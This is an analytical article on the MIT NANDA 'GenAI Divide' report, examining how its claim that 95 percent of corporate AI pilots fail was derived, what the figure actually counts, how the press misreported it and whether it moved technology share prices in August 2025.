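# The MIT NANDA "GenAI Divide" report and its claim that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots fail

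## Who wrote the report, how it was researched and what it argued

The claim that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 26-page report on how companies use generative AI. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote that despite $30–40 billion of corporate investment, "95% of organizations are getting zero return". Two sentences later they switched from organizations to pilots, the limited trials companies run before deciding whether to use a tool widely. "Just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value", they wrote, while the vast majority had no measurable effect on profit and loss.

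*Fortune* reported the 95 percent figure in August 2025 as an MIT finding. Dozens of other outlets repeated it, and commentators partly blamed it for a fall in technology shares. Rob Wiblin, who criticised the report in detail in an April 2026 video for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes much of its fame to the MIT name.

### The authors and Project NANDA

Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Media Lab. Ramesh Raskar is an associate professor there and directs its Camera Culture group. His official MIT Media Lab profile, *Ramesh Raskar*, lists his subjects as distributed AI agents, machine learning and imaging. Pradyumna Chari was a postdoctoral researcher in the same group, and a speaker biography, *Pradyumna Chari*, mentions computer vision, computational imaging and decentralized AI. Neither profile mentions management or survey research. Wiblin admits to picturing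 a peer-reviewed paper from MIT's business school.

Aditya Challapally, the lead author, worked at Microsoft. Kevin Werbach (2025), in the LinkedIn post *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, describes him as a Microsoft scientist who contributed research to Project NANDA and taught an online Stanford course on generative AI. The profile site me.sh, in *Aditya Challapally*, lists him instead as a senior product manager on Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. Wiblin also describes him as a product manager and says he works on AI agents. Wiblin describes Chris Pease as a startup founder who develops and commercialises AI agents. Pease also belonged to NANDA's founding team, according to TDE's *The Rise of the Agentic Economy* (2025).

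An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with some autonomy. Project NANDA, short for Networked AI Agents in Decentralized Architecture, builds infrastructure intended to let billions of agents find one another, check each other's abilities and coordinate work across company boundaries. Raskar founded it in 2025 with Gunjan Sinha. Its main technical contribution is an index, somewhat like an address book, in which each entry points to a cryptographically verifiable record of what an agent can do and where to reach it. By 2026 the project had become the flagship of a Foundation for Agentic Networks, with Pease as president and chief executive, according to *The Agentic Web and the Bazaar Era of AI* (Raskar and Gorskikh, 2026). NANDA's events calendar lists Pease and Chari as co-hosts of its technical office hours.

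Raskar advocates for an open web of agents as well as designing one. He told MIT Sloan, the university's business school, that nine out of ten paths probably lead to corporate control of agents, and that the window for keeping the web of agents open "is closing soon".

### How the team gathered its evidence

From January to June 2025, the team reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, and collected survey responses from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. The team doesn't name the companies it spoke to, for confidentiality. It also doesn't say how it chose the initiatives, which conferences it attended, or how many people declined to take part.

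The interviewers used two questionnaires, which the report prints in an appendix. They asked executives 17 questions, including ones about budgets, building or buying tools, choosing vendors, and whether generative AI had led them to cut staff. Three of the questions bear directly on the 95 percent figure. The interviewers asked how many generative AI pilots the organization had launched since January 2024, how many of those it now deployed at scale, and whether it had observed "measurable ROI from any GenAI deployment" (ROI is return on investment). Deployment means regular use in real work after the pilot, which the report also calls "production" and "implementation".

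Answers to those questions would yield a success rate for pilots and, separately, a share of organizations that had seen no return. The authors publish neither figure. In a passage on building versus buying, they write that they "lack precise data on total initiative volumes", which is odd because their script asked for the number of pilots. Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, read the report several times without finding where the 95 percent came from. He argued that one would expect the authors to say so if 95 percent of respondents had reported no return, and their silence about the answers made him "deeply suspicious".

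The second questionnaire went to functional leaders and users. Its 12 questions cover personal use of chatbots, experience with the employer's tools, and which tasks people would hand to an AI. Some of the wording hints at the report's later explanation. One question is whether the tools "adapt to your workflow over time or feel static", and the next is whether users have seen them improve from feedback. These questions probably lead people to talk about tools that fail to learn, whatever else went wrong with the project.

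"The GenAI Divide" describes its conference survey as "lightweight" and does not print the questions. The survey supplied numbers on adoption, satisfaction and barriers. Return on investment is not among its listed topics, so the claim about zero return seems to be based mainly on the executive interviews, and perhaps partly on the review of public initiatives.

"The GenAI Divide" labels its contents "Preliminary Findings" on the page after the cover and names only one reviewer, Chari, who is also its fourth author. Kimberly Allen, MIT's executive director of media relations, said in December 2025 that MIT investigators had been involved and that the work was unpublished and had not been peer reviewed.

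The authors are fairly candid about the weaknesses of their evidence, at least in the notes and the appendix. They concede that:

- the sample may not represent all kinds of company or all regions;
- organizations willing to discuss their AI troubles may differ from those that declined, and the bias could run towards either bolder or more cautious adopters;
- measures of success vary between organizations, which limits comparison;
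- other improvements in a business, and outside economic conditions, complicate any measurement of return;
- six months of observation may be too short for complex systems, so that the results may understate success.

They add that their deployment figures are "directionally accurate" and come from individual interviews rather than official company reporting. Werbach objects that this makes no sense for a claim as specific as 95 percent with zero return. The appendix also mentions confidence intervals from bootstrap resampling, which repeatedly draws from the data in hand to estimate how much a figure might vary between samples, but the authors print no such interval. The 95 percent figure appears in the executive summary without any of these cautions.

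### High adoption, little transformation and the "learning gap"

Challapally and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between general-purpose and task-specific tools. General-purpose tools are chatbots and assistants for many tasks, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. Task-specific tools, which the authors also call "custom" or "enterprise-grade", are systems that a company builds or buys for one business process, such as reviewing contracts. The authors find that companies and their employees have widely adopted general-purpose tools, but that these mostly improve individual productivity. They argue that task-specific tools should change a company's results, but that few get past the pilot.

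The GenAI Divide reports that adoption is high but transformation is rare. It measures transformation with an "AI Market Disruption Index", which scores industries from 0 to 5 on five components: shifts in market share among the leading firms, revenue growth at young AI companies, new business models, changes in user behaviour, and executive reorganizations that companies attributed to AI. Only technology and media showed clear disruption, and media and telecom scored only 2. Energy and materials scored 0. The report gives the number of sectors as eight in its summary and nine in its body, and its table lists eight. A manufacturing executive told the researchers that "in our operations, nothing fundamental has shifted", though the company was processing some contracts faster.

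This test is demanding, because a firm that used generative AI to cut costs but kept the same place in the market would barely register on it. "The GenAI Divide" credits professional services with efficiency gains, yet places the sector on the wrong side of its divide. Generative AI could therefore have been quite useful for ordinary work in mid-2025, even in sectors with low scores.

The GenAI Divide report attributes stalled pilots mainly to what it calls the learning gap, rather than to infrastructure, regulation or talent. It argues that most generative AI systems "do not retain feedback, adapt to context, or improve over time", and that they fit badly into existing workflows. The report means learning by the software, but Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, told *Fortune*'s readers that people and organizations had not understood how to use the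 tools. THE Journal's *Most Organizations See No Business Return on Gen AI Investments* describes the report's argument correctly.

The evidence for the learning gap is mixed. Sponsors and users in the 52 organizations rated how often they met common barriers, on a scale from 1 to 10. Unwillingness to adopt new tools ranked first, followed by concerns about the quality of the model's output, poor user experience, weak executive sponsorship and difficult change management. None of the five is plainly a lack of memory or learning. "The GenAI Divide" calls the first result predictable and does not discuss it further. It calls the second puzzling, because the same people liked ChatGPT in private, and supposes that output suffers when a system lacks context.

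They then asked what kept people from using chatbots in core work. The four answers in their chart are that the tool does not learn from feedback, needs too much context each time, resists customization, and breaks in unusual cases without adapting. All four are versions of the learning gap, so the chart shows only how those complaints rank against each other, not how they compare with cost, legal risk or plain error. In another exhibit, 70 percent of respondents preferred AI for quick tasks such as emails, and 90 percent preferred a human for complex projects lasting weeks. The report concludes that the dividing line is memory and adaptability rather than intelligence. But respondents would show the same preference if they simply thought that the AI of early 2025 was not good enough at long projects.

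The report's best example is a corporate lawyer whose firm had paid $50,000 for a contract-analysis tool. She kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting because, she said, it "consistently produces better outputs" and let her steer the conversation, whereas the purchased tool gave rigid summaries. But she would not rely on ChatGPT for sensitive contracts, because it forgot clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes. Her complaint about ChatGPT is exactly the learning gap the report describes, while her complaint about the purchased tool is about quality and flexibility.

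### The remedy: agentic AI from outside vendors

*The GenAI Divide* proposes agentic AI as the solution to AI tools' lack of memory, defining it as "the class of systems that embeds persistent memory and iterative learning by design". Most people who use the term mean autonomy. The project's own page, MIT Media Lab's *Nanda*, describes agents as entities that plan, reason, communicate and execute tasks on someone's behalf, and doesn't mention memory. The report builds memory and learning into the term, so agentic AI closes the learning gap by definition. As evidence that the agents on sale in 2025 actually did so, the report only briefly mentions early experiments in customer service, payments and sales.

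The authors also advise companies to buy AI tools rather than build their own. In their interviews, outside partnerships reached deployment about twice as often as internal projects, though they warn that the difference may reflect the kind of company that chooses to buy. They say successful buyers treat an AI vendor like an outsourcing firm, hold it to business results and let line managers pick the projects. They also urge buyers to move quickly, because they expect companies to lock in vendors within about 18 months, after which the cost of retraining a rival system will make switching nearly impossible. They base this forecast on accounts from 17 procurement and sourcing leaders, supported by public procurement records.

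"The GenAI Divide" names three frameworks as the emerging infrastructure for the transition: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools and data; Agent-to-Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents; and NANDA, the MIT project behind the report. It says that "Agentic AI and memory frameworks (like NANDA and MCP)" will determine which vendors can help. It also predicts an "agentic web" in which software finds suppliers, negotiates terms and pays through blockchain contracts.

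The report's findings about what worked in 2025 are hard to reconcile with that picture. The products that succeeded were call summarization, document automation and code generation for repetitive tasks, all narrow and easy to set up. A grid of procurement tools lists negotiation bots under early pilots and full procurement orchestration under "Fails". A few pages later, the report states, without citing a source, that procurement agents in early experiments were finding suppliers and negotiating by themselves.

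### The charge of a conflict of interest

Wiblin finds the report's remedy suspiciously convenient. Four people who build or commercialise AI agents wrote the report, which concludes that business AI fails because it lacks what agents provide, that companies should buy it from outside, and that NANDA is among the best ways forward. They published it under the MIT name and disclosed no conflict of interest. Wiblin does not accuse them of bad faith, and thinks they sincerely believe in their technology and are probably right that it will help businesses.

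This is mostly accurate. NANDA's name is on the cover, and the acknowledgments describe what the project builds, so an attentive reader could make the connection. But the authors do not name their employers or describe their tie to NANDA as a competing interest. Wiblin's word "selling" fits the project only loosely because NANDA is open source, though it benefits from adoption and sponsorship. Project NANDA's website has carried a promise of continued support from a vice-president of Mitsubishi Electric and an endorsement from the technology chief of HCLTech, an IT services company. By 2026 the Media Lab was asking sponsors of its research on agents for $50,000 per theme.

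Kahn had raised the same issue in August 2025 but was less critical. He wrote that NANDA "might have an incentive" to suggest that current methods were failing and that its protocol would help, but that there was no indication it had skewed its results or framed them in a particular light. Sukhareva (2025), in *GenAI Fails to Pay Off*, published the same day, did see framing in favour of NANDA's agenda but treated it as minor, writing "Nothing criminal so far". Researchers often find a problem and propose their own solution.

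Kahn's caution about the results is fair, although nobody outside the team could detect skewed numbers without the interview data, which Werbach asked NANDA to release. Sukhareva has the stronger argument about the framing. The prompts about static tools, the quick dismissal of the most common barrier and the tailored definition of agentic AI all favour the same product. Honest conviction could explain that pattern as easily as commercial interest, and either way it weakens the diagnosis and the remedy more than the count of tools that reached deployment. As far as is known, the four authors have not answered the charge in public, and Allen's statement for MIT concerned only the status of the work.

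## What the 95 percent figure counts

Challapally and colleagues give the figure in at least five versions, sometimes as 95 percent failing and sometimes as 5 percent succeeding. The denominator changes from one version to the next.

| Where it appears | Share of what | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the executive summary | Organizations | 95 percent get "zero return" |
| Two sentences later | "Integrated AI pilots" | 5 percent are "extracting millions in value" |
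| Section on pilots | Custom enterprise tools | 5 percent "reach production" |
| Text below the chart in that section | "Enterprise AI solutions" | 95 percent fail |
| Box on myths about generative AI | Enterprises | 5 percent have AI tools "integrated in workflows at scale" |

These are different claims. A company could run ten pilots, abandon nine and profit from the tenth. A custom tool could reach production and save money, but far less than millions. A company could also profit from ChatGPT without trying a custom tool.

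The report includes a chart only for the production figure. It gives no count, table or survey result for the other versions, which probably restate the production figure in stronger words. Werbach looked for the source of the "zero return" claim and found only this "much narrower" number. He also pointed out that, under the report's definition of success, a tool counted as unsuccessful may still have produced some return.

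Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, blames headline writers for combining the production figure with the zero-return claim. But the MIT report's executive summary had already largely combined the two by stating that the "vast majority" of pilots have no measurable effect on profit and loss. A journalist could fairly shorten that to "95 percent of pilots fail".

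### The chart behind the number

The chart follows two kinds of tool through three stages:

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose tools | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

"The GenAI Divide" doesn't say what these percentages are shares of. The simplest reading is that all six are shares of the organizations in the sample. The executive summary supports this, since it begins the same sequence with "Sixty percent of organizations evaluated such tools".

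On that reading, 80 percent of the organizations never piloted a task-specific tool, so they had no pilot that could fail. The 5 percent that succeeded are a quarter of the 20 percent that did. Wiblin compares the 95 percent claim to saying that 95 percent of Tinder users have failing marriages, when most of them have never been on a date. Raynovich, in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, written for the research firm Futuriom, makes the same point using drivers who don't own a car.

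The arithmetic in "The GenAI Divide" also favours a single base for its percentages. The report gives general-purpose tools a pilot-to-implementation rate of about 83 percent, which is close to 40 ÷ 50 = 80 percent. So for chatbots it divided the organizations that succeeded by the organizations that ran a pilot. For task-specific tools it instead subtracted 5 from 100 and called the result a "95% failure rate". The same subtraction would give chatbots a 60 percent failure rate, although the report describes them as a success with users.

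Each percentage could instead be a share of the stage before it. Raynovich reads part of the chart this way, taking the 60 percent as a share of the 80 percent. But if 60 percent of organizations investigated task-specific tools, 20 percent of those ran a pilot and 5 percent of those succeeded, 0.6 percent of all organizations succeeded, which is about a third of one company in a sample of 52.

The 25 percent figure therefore seems the best reading of the chart, but it is a rate for organizations, not pilots. Suppose ten organizations each ran six pilots, and three of the sixty pilots succeeded, each at a different organization. Then 30 percent of the organizations had a success, but only 5 percent of the pilots succeeded. A low success rate per pilot is plausible, since a chief information officer told the researchers about seeing "dozens of demos this year", of which "maybe one or two are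 genuinely useful".

This is the best defence of the headline, but it would need the number of pilots, which is unpublished. Wiblin goes too far in the other direction by concluding that a quarter of custom *applications* rapidly turn a profit, because the chart cannot support any success rate for individual applications.

### Two or three organizations

The chart's figures come from interviews, so the base is most likely the 52 organizations interviewed. Five percent of 52 is 2.6, so the reported 5 percent must be rounded from either two organizations (3.8 percent) or three (5.8 percent).

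If three of 52 organizations succeeded, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1 to 16 percent. Roughly, any rate in that range could plausibly have produced three successes in a random sample of 52. The 95 percent here is a statistical convention, unrelated to the reported failure rate. Wiblin, who also estimates that two or three companies succeeded, says the true rate could be three times higher or lower, which is about right.

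The success rate among organizations that ran a pilot is much less certain. About ten of the 52 organizations (20 percent) ran one, and three successes out of ten give an interval of about 7 to 65 percent. Critics who replace the 5 percent with 25 percent are using an even less certain number. Wiblin calls the 25 percent "very impressive" without giving its margin of error, then complains a few minutes later that the sample is tiny.

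Rounding adds to the problem. If the authors rounded the 20 percent to the nearest ten, 8 to 12 organizations might have run pilots. With two or three successes, that alone could put the rate anywhere from 17 to 38 percent. Rounding may also explain why the authors give 83 percent for chatbots instead of 80. Twenty successes among 24 organizations would give 83 percent. Twenty is 38 percent of 52, which rounds to 40, and 24 is 46 percent, which rounds to 50.

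The 95 percent figure might be based on public AI initiatives rather than the interviews. In Axios' *MIT study on AI profits rattles tech investors*, Challapally describes the work as a study of 300 such initiatives. Five percent of 300 would be 15 initiatives, with a narrower interval of about 3 to 8 percent. But companies that announce an AI project seldom publish its effect on their profits, so it is hard to see how the team could have counted failures among these initiatives.

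All of these intervals allow only for chance and assume a random sample, but "The GenAI Divide" doesn't explain how its authors chose the organizations. It also gives no interval of its own, an important omission when the main figure may depend on three companies. Still, even at the top of the 1 to 16 percent range, 84 percent of organizations would have no successful task-specific tool. The small sample casts more doubt on the exact figure than on the idea that such successes were rare in early 2025.

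### Two definitions of success

"The GenAI Divide" gives two definitions of success. In a note under the chart, a task-specific tool counts as successfully implemented if users or executives have remarked on a "marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L impact". In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot with measurable KPIs (key performance indicators, the numbers a company uses to track results). According to the appendix, the team also measured return on investment six months after the pilot, "adjusted for department size", but the appendix doesn't explain the adjustment.

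The first definition depends on opinion and has no deadline. The second requires measurement, but a tool could meet it without earning anything. Three imaginary projects, each in regular use after its pilot, show how much the definitions differ. The first two projects have KPIs.

| Project | "Marked and sustained" effect | Deployment with KPIs, return measured at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks even | Fails on profit, but passes if people noticed a large gain in productivity | Passes as a deployment, with zero return |
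| Pays off in month nine | Depends on the date of the interview, and on whether productivity rose earlier | Passes as a deployment, with no return yet |
| Saves time that nobody measures | Passes if users find the saving large and lasting | Fails, because it has no KPI |

The first two projects could therefore count as both successes and cases of zero return. Projects like the third are probably common. Discussing a tool that would help the team work faster, a procurement executive at a large drug company asked the researchers, "how do I quantify that impact?"

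Critics have tended to merge the definitions or pick one. Wiblin combines the strict part of each, saying that a project had to show a marked and sustained effect within six months, and that one that breaks even or will become profitable next year counts as a failure. This fairly describes how a project could end up in the "zero return" group, but the note under the chart sets no six-month limit, and both of these projects would count as deployments under the appendix's definition.

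Marketing AI Institute's *That Viral MIT Study Claiming 95% of AI Pilots Fail* reports a different objection from the institute's founder, Paul Roetzer, who argues that the study looked only at direct effects on profit and ignored efficiency, lower costs, customer retention and better conversion of sales leads. This is partly wrong. The chart's definition includes productivity, and the interviewers asked executives about cost savings, productivity and retention. The study also reports a 10 percent improvement in customer retention and 40 percent faster qualification of sales leads at the best companies. Roetzer's objection holds against the phrase "zero return", but not against the production figure.

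BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) makes the narrower and more convincing criticism that the definition can make modest returns look like no progress. If a tool saves each user ten minutes a day, for example, people might never consider its effect "marked".

Timing affects the figure under either definition. The research ended in June 2025, so the team could take a six-month measurement only for pilots that had finished by December 2024. "The GenAI Divide" reports that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation, while the fastest mid-sized companies took about 90 days. A large company that started a pilot in the autumn of 2024 could have been on schedule when interviewed and still have been missing from the 5 percent. The chart has no category for pilots in progress. Such cases support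 the report's warning that six months may be too short.

### Buying and building

Challapally and colleagues write that external partnerships "reached deployment" about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for tools that companies built themselves. These numbers don't fit with the rest of the report. The overall rate has to lie between the two, so it cannot be 5 percent or 25 percent. The authors say they saw far more building than buying, so the overall rate should be nearer to 33 percent. With four internal projects for every purchase, for example, it would be about 40 percent.

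The numbers would be consistent if "deployment" here meant only that a company switched the tool on, whether or not it had a marked effect. But then a third or more of custom projects would have reached regular use, whereas the executive summary puts the share that "reached production" at 5 percent.

The table that accompanies the claim suggests another explanation, that two-thirds of the successful tools came from outside partners and one-third from internal teams. Its heading is "% of Deployments", and its two figures, 66 and 33, look like shares of a total because they add up to almost 100. "The GenAI Divide" also says that partnerships had a higher "share of successful deployments", although elsewhere it says that such pilots were twice as likely to reach full deployment.

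If the figures are shares, they could come from as few as three cases. Two purchased tools and one internal tool would give 67 and 33 percent after rounding, and the 5 percent probably also represents three organizations. This is a guess, since any total divisible by three could give the same shares, but nothing in the report rules it out.

This reading would make buying look better relative to building. If companies started three internal projects for every purchase, and purchases still produced two-thirds of the successes, then purchases succeeded six times as often as internal projects, not twice as often as the authors claim. The real ratio depends on how many projects of each kind companies started, which the authors don't know.

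The comparison is also uneven. The external group consists of partnerships with "learning-capable, customized tools", whereas the internal group apparently includes every internal build. The report therefore selects purchased tools that have the qualities it presents as causes of success. Kahn wrote that internal builds worked "only one-third as often" as purchases, but the figures imply half as often.

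### The use that the headline leaves out

The production figure covers only task-specific tools, so it leaves out what "The GenAI Divide" calls the "shadow AI economy", in which employees use personal accounts with ChatGPT, Claude and similar services for work, often without their employer's approval. Workers at more than 90 percent of the companies surveyed reported regular use of such accounts, while only 40 percent of companies had bought an official subscription.

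"The GenAI Divide" says that shadow AI "often delivers better ROI than formal initiatives". It gives no figures for this, but if this is right, many of the organizations with "zero return" were getting a return through their employees' personal AI accounts. Both statements can be true only if a return has to appear in the company's financial results and the benefits of shadow AI never appear there.

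"The GenAI Divide" takes roughly that position on general-purpose tools. Wiblin replies that this is like saying a faster van improves a driver's delivery speed but not the delivery company's business. His analogy is slightly too quick, because saved time improves a company's finances only if the company sells more or spends less, and an employee who finishes a report early may just have an easier afternoon. The main problem is that the report accepts a productivity gain alone as success for a task-specific tool but discounts the same gain from a chatbot. If the same standard applied to both, as many as 40 percent of organizations might count as successful because of their official chatbots alone.

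The 90 percent figure is a share of companies, not workers. A company seems to count if the people the team spoke to there reported using personal tools. Readers could easily mistake it for a share of workers because the report's chart uses the label "Employees who use LLMs regularly" (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots). Wiblin (2026) makes this mistake in the written summary of the video, which refers to "over 90% of staff". The gap between 90 and 40 percent is less striking than it sounds, because a company is much more likely to have one enthusiastic employee with a free account than a company-wide contract.

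### What "directionally accurate" can defend

"The GenAI Divide" describes its chart's numbers as "directionally accurate", and the direction they show is that task-specific tools stall far more often than chatbots. If the percentages refer to 52 organizations, about 21 of the 26 that piloted general-purpose tools succeeded with them, compared with about 3 of the 10 that piloted task-specific tools. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. However, the test assumes that the two groups are separate, and many organizations must belong to both.

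The report may also have judged the two kinds of tool by different standards, which is a bigger problem. Its definition of "successfully implemented", given under the chart, applies only to task-specific tools, and it gives none for general-purpose ones. The 40 percent of organizations that "successfully implemented" a general-purpose tool matches the 40 percent that had bought a subscription, so buying one may have been enough to count. Some of the steep drop for task-specific tools could come from the stricter standard.

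Some criticisms of the count are no better than the count itself. Raynovich argues that 95 percent of companies can't be failing, because Futuriom has collected more than 130 case studies in which companies report gains from AI. Raynovich admits that the collection favours successes. It also doesn't include a count of all the companies that tried AI, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Even 5 percent of the world's companies could supply far more than 130 success stories.

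Kahn defended the finding by arguing that earlier surveys had also found high failure rates for AI pilots, and BigDATAwire wrote that even critics admit it reflects what many corporate teams quietly feel about missing returns. These are reasons to believe that many projects stalled, but they don't support the specific figure of 95 percent or the claim of "zero return".

Challapally's comments to the press don't clarify what the 95 percent figure counts. He told *Fortune* (2025) that some large companies' pilots and some young startups were "really excelling", and *Fortune* wrote that implementation was "falling short" at 95 percent of companies in the dataset, a much weaker claim than zero return. None of the four authors is known to have publicly answered the criticisms of the count. A table of how many organizations investigated, piloted and implemented each kind of tool, with the number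 of pilots at each, would resolve most of those criticisms.

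## How the press spread the claim and how share prices moved

The claim reached a wide public through *Fortune*'s newsletter for finance executives. On Monday 18 August 2025, at 6:54 a.m. New York time, Estrada (2025) wrote in *MIT report* that "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". Estrada had interviewed Challapally and quoted the report's own sentence about a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions", so the confusion between organizations and pilots was already in the report. Several other details in the *Fortune* article don't match the report.

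### *Fortune*'s numbers

| | *Fortune*, 18 August | The report |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 150, with leaders | Representatives of 52 organizations |
| Survey | 350 employees | 153 senior leaders |
| Internal builds compared with purchased tools | Succeed "one-third as often" | Succeed half as often (33 against 67 percent) |
| What the top 5 percent achieved | "Rapid revenue acceleration" | "Millions in value", or a marked effect on productivity or profit |

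The error about internal builds was probably a slip in which "one-third of the time" became "one-third as often". Estrada gave purchased tools a 67 percent success rate, so the second wording would put internal builds at 22 percent rather than 33.

The phrase about revenue matters more, because it sets a stricter standard for success than any version in the report. It also conflicts with a later paragraph of the same article, where Estrada writes that the best returns came from back-office automation. Those returns were savings, such as lower spending on outside agencies.

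The sample sizes are harder to explain. The figure of 150 could be roughly three interviews at each of the 52 organizations, or a garbled version of the 153 survey responses. Nothing in the report obviously corresponds to the 350 employees. Challapally may have given the figures in the interview, or they may come from an earlier draft, but neither *Fortune* nor the four authors are known to have explained them. Wiblin complains that *Fortune* never corrected the numbers, and in late June 2026 its page still had the original ones and no correction notice.

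Other writers copied these figures, beginning with Estrada's colleagues. Two days later, Smith (2025) repeated the 150 interviews and 350 employees in *AI anxiety has sent markets into a tizzy*. *Fortune* disclosed in a note under the article that it used generative AI to help with the first draft and that an editor verified the information. Kahn gave the same sample the day after Smith's article.

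*Nearly 95% of Companies Saw Zero Return on In-House AI Investments* (Shibu, 2025), published in *Entrepreneur*, used the inflated sample but correctly put the success rate of internal builds at one-third. Its headline added a mistake by limiting the claim to in-house AI, since Challapally and colleagues had also included systems that companies bought from vendors.

Some smaller outlets reported the sample correctly. PPC Land's *MIT reveals 95% of GenAI initiatives fail* and BIIA's *95% of companies using generative AI getting zero return* both said that the study interviewed people from 52 organizations and surveyed 153 leaders. As their titles suggest, they were no more careful than other outlets about the 95 percent figure.

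### Who could read the report

Wiblin blames part of the problem on the difficulty of getting the report. When the *Fortune* story went viral, Wiblin says, the report "wasn't publicly available anywhere", and the link to it opened a Google form that asked for personal details and the reader's plans for using the agentic web. The form was still there on 13 February 2026, when Wiblin recorded *'95% of AI Pilots Fail'* (2026). Raynovich had complained about the same "cryptic form" in August 2025.

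Wiblin is right about the official route, but he overstates the case when he says the claim became conventional wisdom before anyone could read the study. By Tuesday 19 August, Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) had quoted whole sentences from the executive summary. Copies were also available without the form. Hill's *Seven takeaways from the Gen AI Divide report everybody's talking about* linked to a PDF for readers of the telecoms site RCR Wireless. A library entry for the report by Challapally and colleagues gives the address of another PDF, in the August 2025 upload folder of the trade site AI News.

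None of this proves that an open copy existed on the Monday. The public probably had to fill in the form for at least the first day or so, while reporters who asked could get the text.

Poor access to the report also can't explain all the errors. Shibu quoted the executive summary's phrase about "brittle workflows, lack of contextual learning, and misalignment with day-to-day operations", but repeated *Fortune*'s incorrect figures for the study's sample, even though the correct ones are on the page after the cover.

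### What share prices did

The New York market opened about two and a half hours after Estrada's article appeared. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, rose less than 0.1 percent that Monday, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 8/18/2025* (2025). The S&P 500, which covers large American companies of all kinds, ended flat.

The Nasdaq fell 314.82 points on Tuesday, according to the Associated Press article *Wall Street falls further from its records*. That is 1.46 percent, which explains why some outlets reported 1.4 percent and others 1.5. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 3.5 percent, the chip designer Arm fell 5 percent, and the data-analytics company Palantir fell 9.4 percent.

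Nearly 70 percent of the companies in the S&P 500 ended the day higher, according to *What tech pressure says about the AI trade*, a client note from the Swiss bank UBS. Utilities, property companies and makers of household staples did better than the market. The index still lost 0.6 percent because the falling technology companies carry so much weight in it.

The selling spread to Asia overnight. *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the chipmaker TSMC fell 4.2 percent and the investment group SoftBank more than 7 percent. Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, barely fell.

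On Wednesday morning Nvidia was down as much as 3.9 percent, but it recovered almost all of that by the close. The Nasdaq finished 0.7 percent lower, according to AP's *Wall Street steadies* (2025). On Friday hopes of lower interest rates set off a rally, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, reached a record. Closing figures in WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 8/25/2025* (2025) imply that the Nasdaq ended that Friday at about 21,497. It had regained more than half of Tuesday's loss and was 0.6 percent below its level before the fall.

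AI shares dropped again at the end of the month, this time on news from the companies. Fortune's *Tech stocks head south* (2025) pointed to Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which had grown strongly but missed analysts' expectations. It also cited Super Micro Computer, a hardware company that had cut its revenue forecast for the year from $40 billion to $33 billion. On 28 August, Super Micro also admitted to weaknesses in its financial controls. The company's shares lost 27 percent over the month.

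### Did the report cause the fall?

Many people who repeated the 95 percent claim also said it had moved the market, though there is little evidence that it did. Wiblin also says it moved the market, despite calling the study "incredibly weak".

The evidence linking the report to the fall in share prices consists mostly of remarks by market professionals. The *Financial Times*, as reproduced in Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks Hit By Concerns Over Future of AI Boom* (2025), wrote that traders "pinned some of the declines" on the report, but named none of them. UBS told clients that "some of the fall was attributed" to the report, but didn't say by whom. UBS also wrote that 95 percent of corporations "polled" had reported no measurable return, though Challapally and colleagues published no such poll result.

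*Wall Street falls as Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars keep sinking* (AP, 2025) called the study "one possible contributor", citing Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, head of equities at UBS's wealth-management arm. UBS's note and AP's story therefore amount to one bank's opinion. AP added that high valuations might be the larger factor. AP's closing story on Tuesday, the day of the fall, hadn't mentioned the study.

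Headlines soon dropped the caution. A trade site for plant managers ran an earlier version of the same AP story, *Nvidia, Palantir and Other AI Stars Keep Falling Sharply* (2025), under the line "A warning from an MIT study could be the cause." *The warning signs the AI bubble is about to burst* (Field, 2025), in *The Telegraph*, described a "shock sell-off" after the study. At *Fortune*, Nolan thought the report had "in part" sparked the selling, while Nusca (2025), in *Just don't call it an AI bubble*, offered it as one explanation and then added, "Or maybe it's just a small correction."

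The timing doesn't help the case much. If the news was as alarming as the headlines suggested, investors had all of Monday's session to react to *Fortune*'s article and didn't. The story might have needed a day to reach trading desks, and Nusca guessed that it "may have started to sink in". But a delay of that length leaves room for other causes:

- **Sam Altman's remarks.** The head of OpenAI told reporters late the previous week that "investors as a whole are overexcited about AI" and that some would get "very burnt". Monday's calm counts against this explanation too, since Altman spoke before the *Fortune* article came out.
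- **Andrew Left's attack on Palantir.** Left, a short-seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls), renewed his criticism of the company, and Smith linked this to Palantir's drop. It could explain why Palantir fell furthest, but not directly why Arm or Nvidia fell.
- **High valuations.** Palantir had gained 130 percent in 2025 before that Tuesday, and Nvidia 35.5 percent. Shares that have risen so quickly can fall hard on little news, though this doesn't explain why they fell on that particular day.
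- **The Jackson Hole speech.** Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, was due to speak that Friday, and strategists at Bank of America warned that he might disappoint investors who expected a cut in interest rates.

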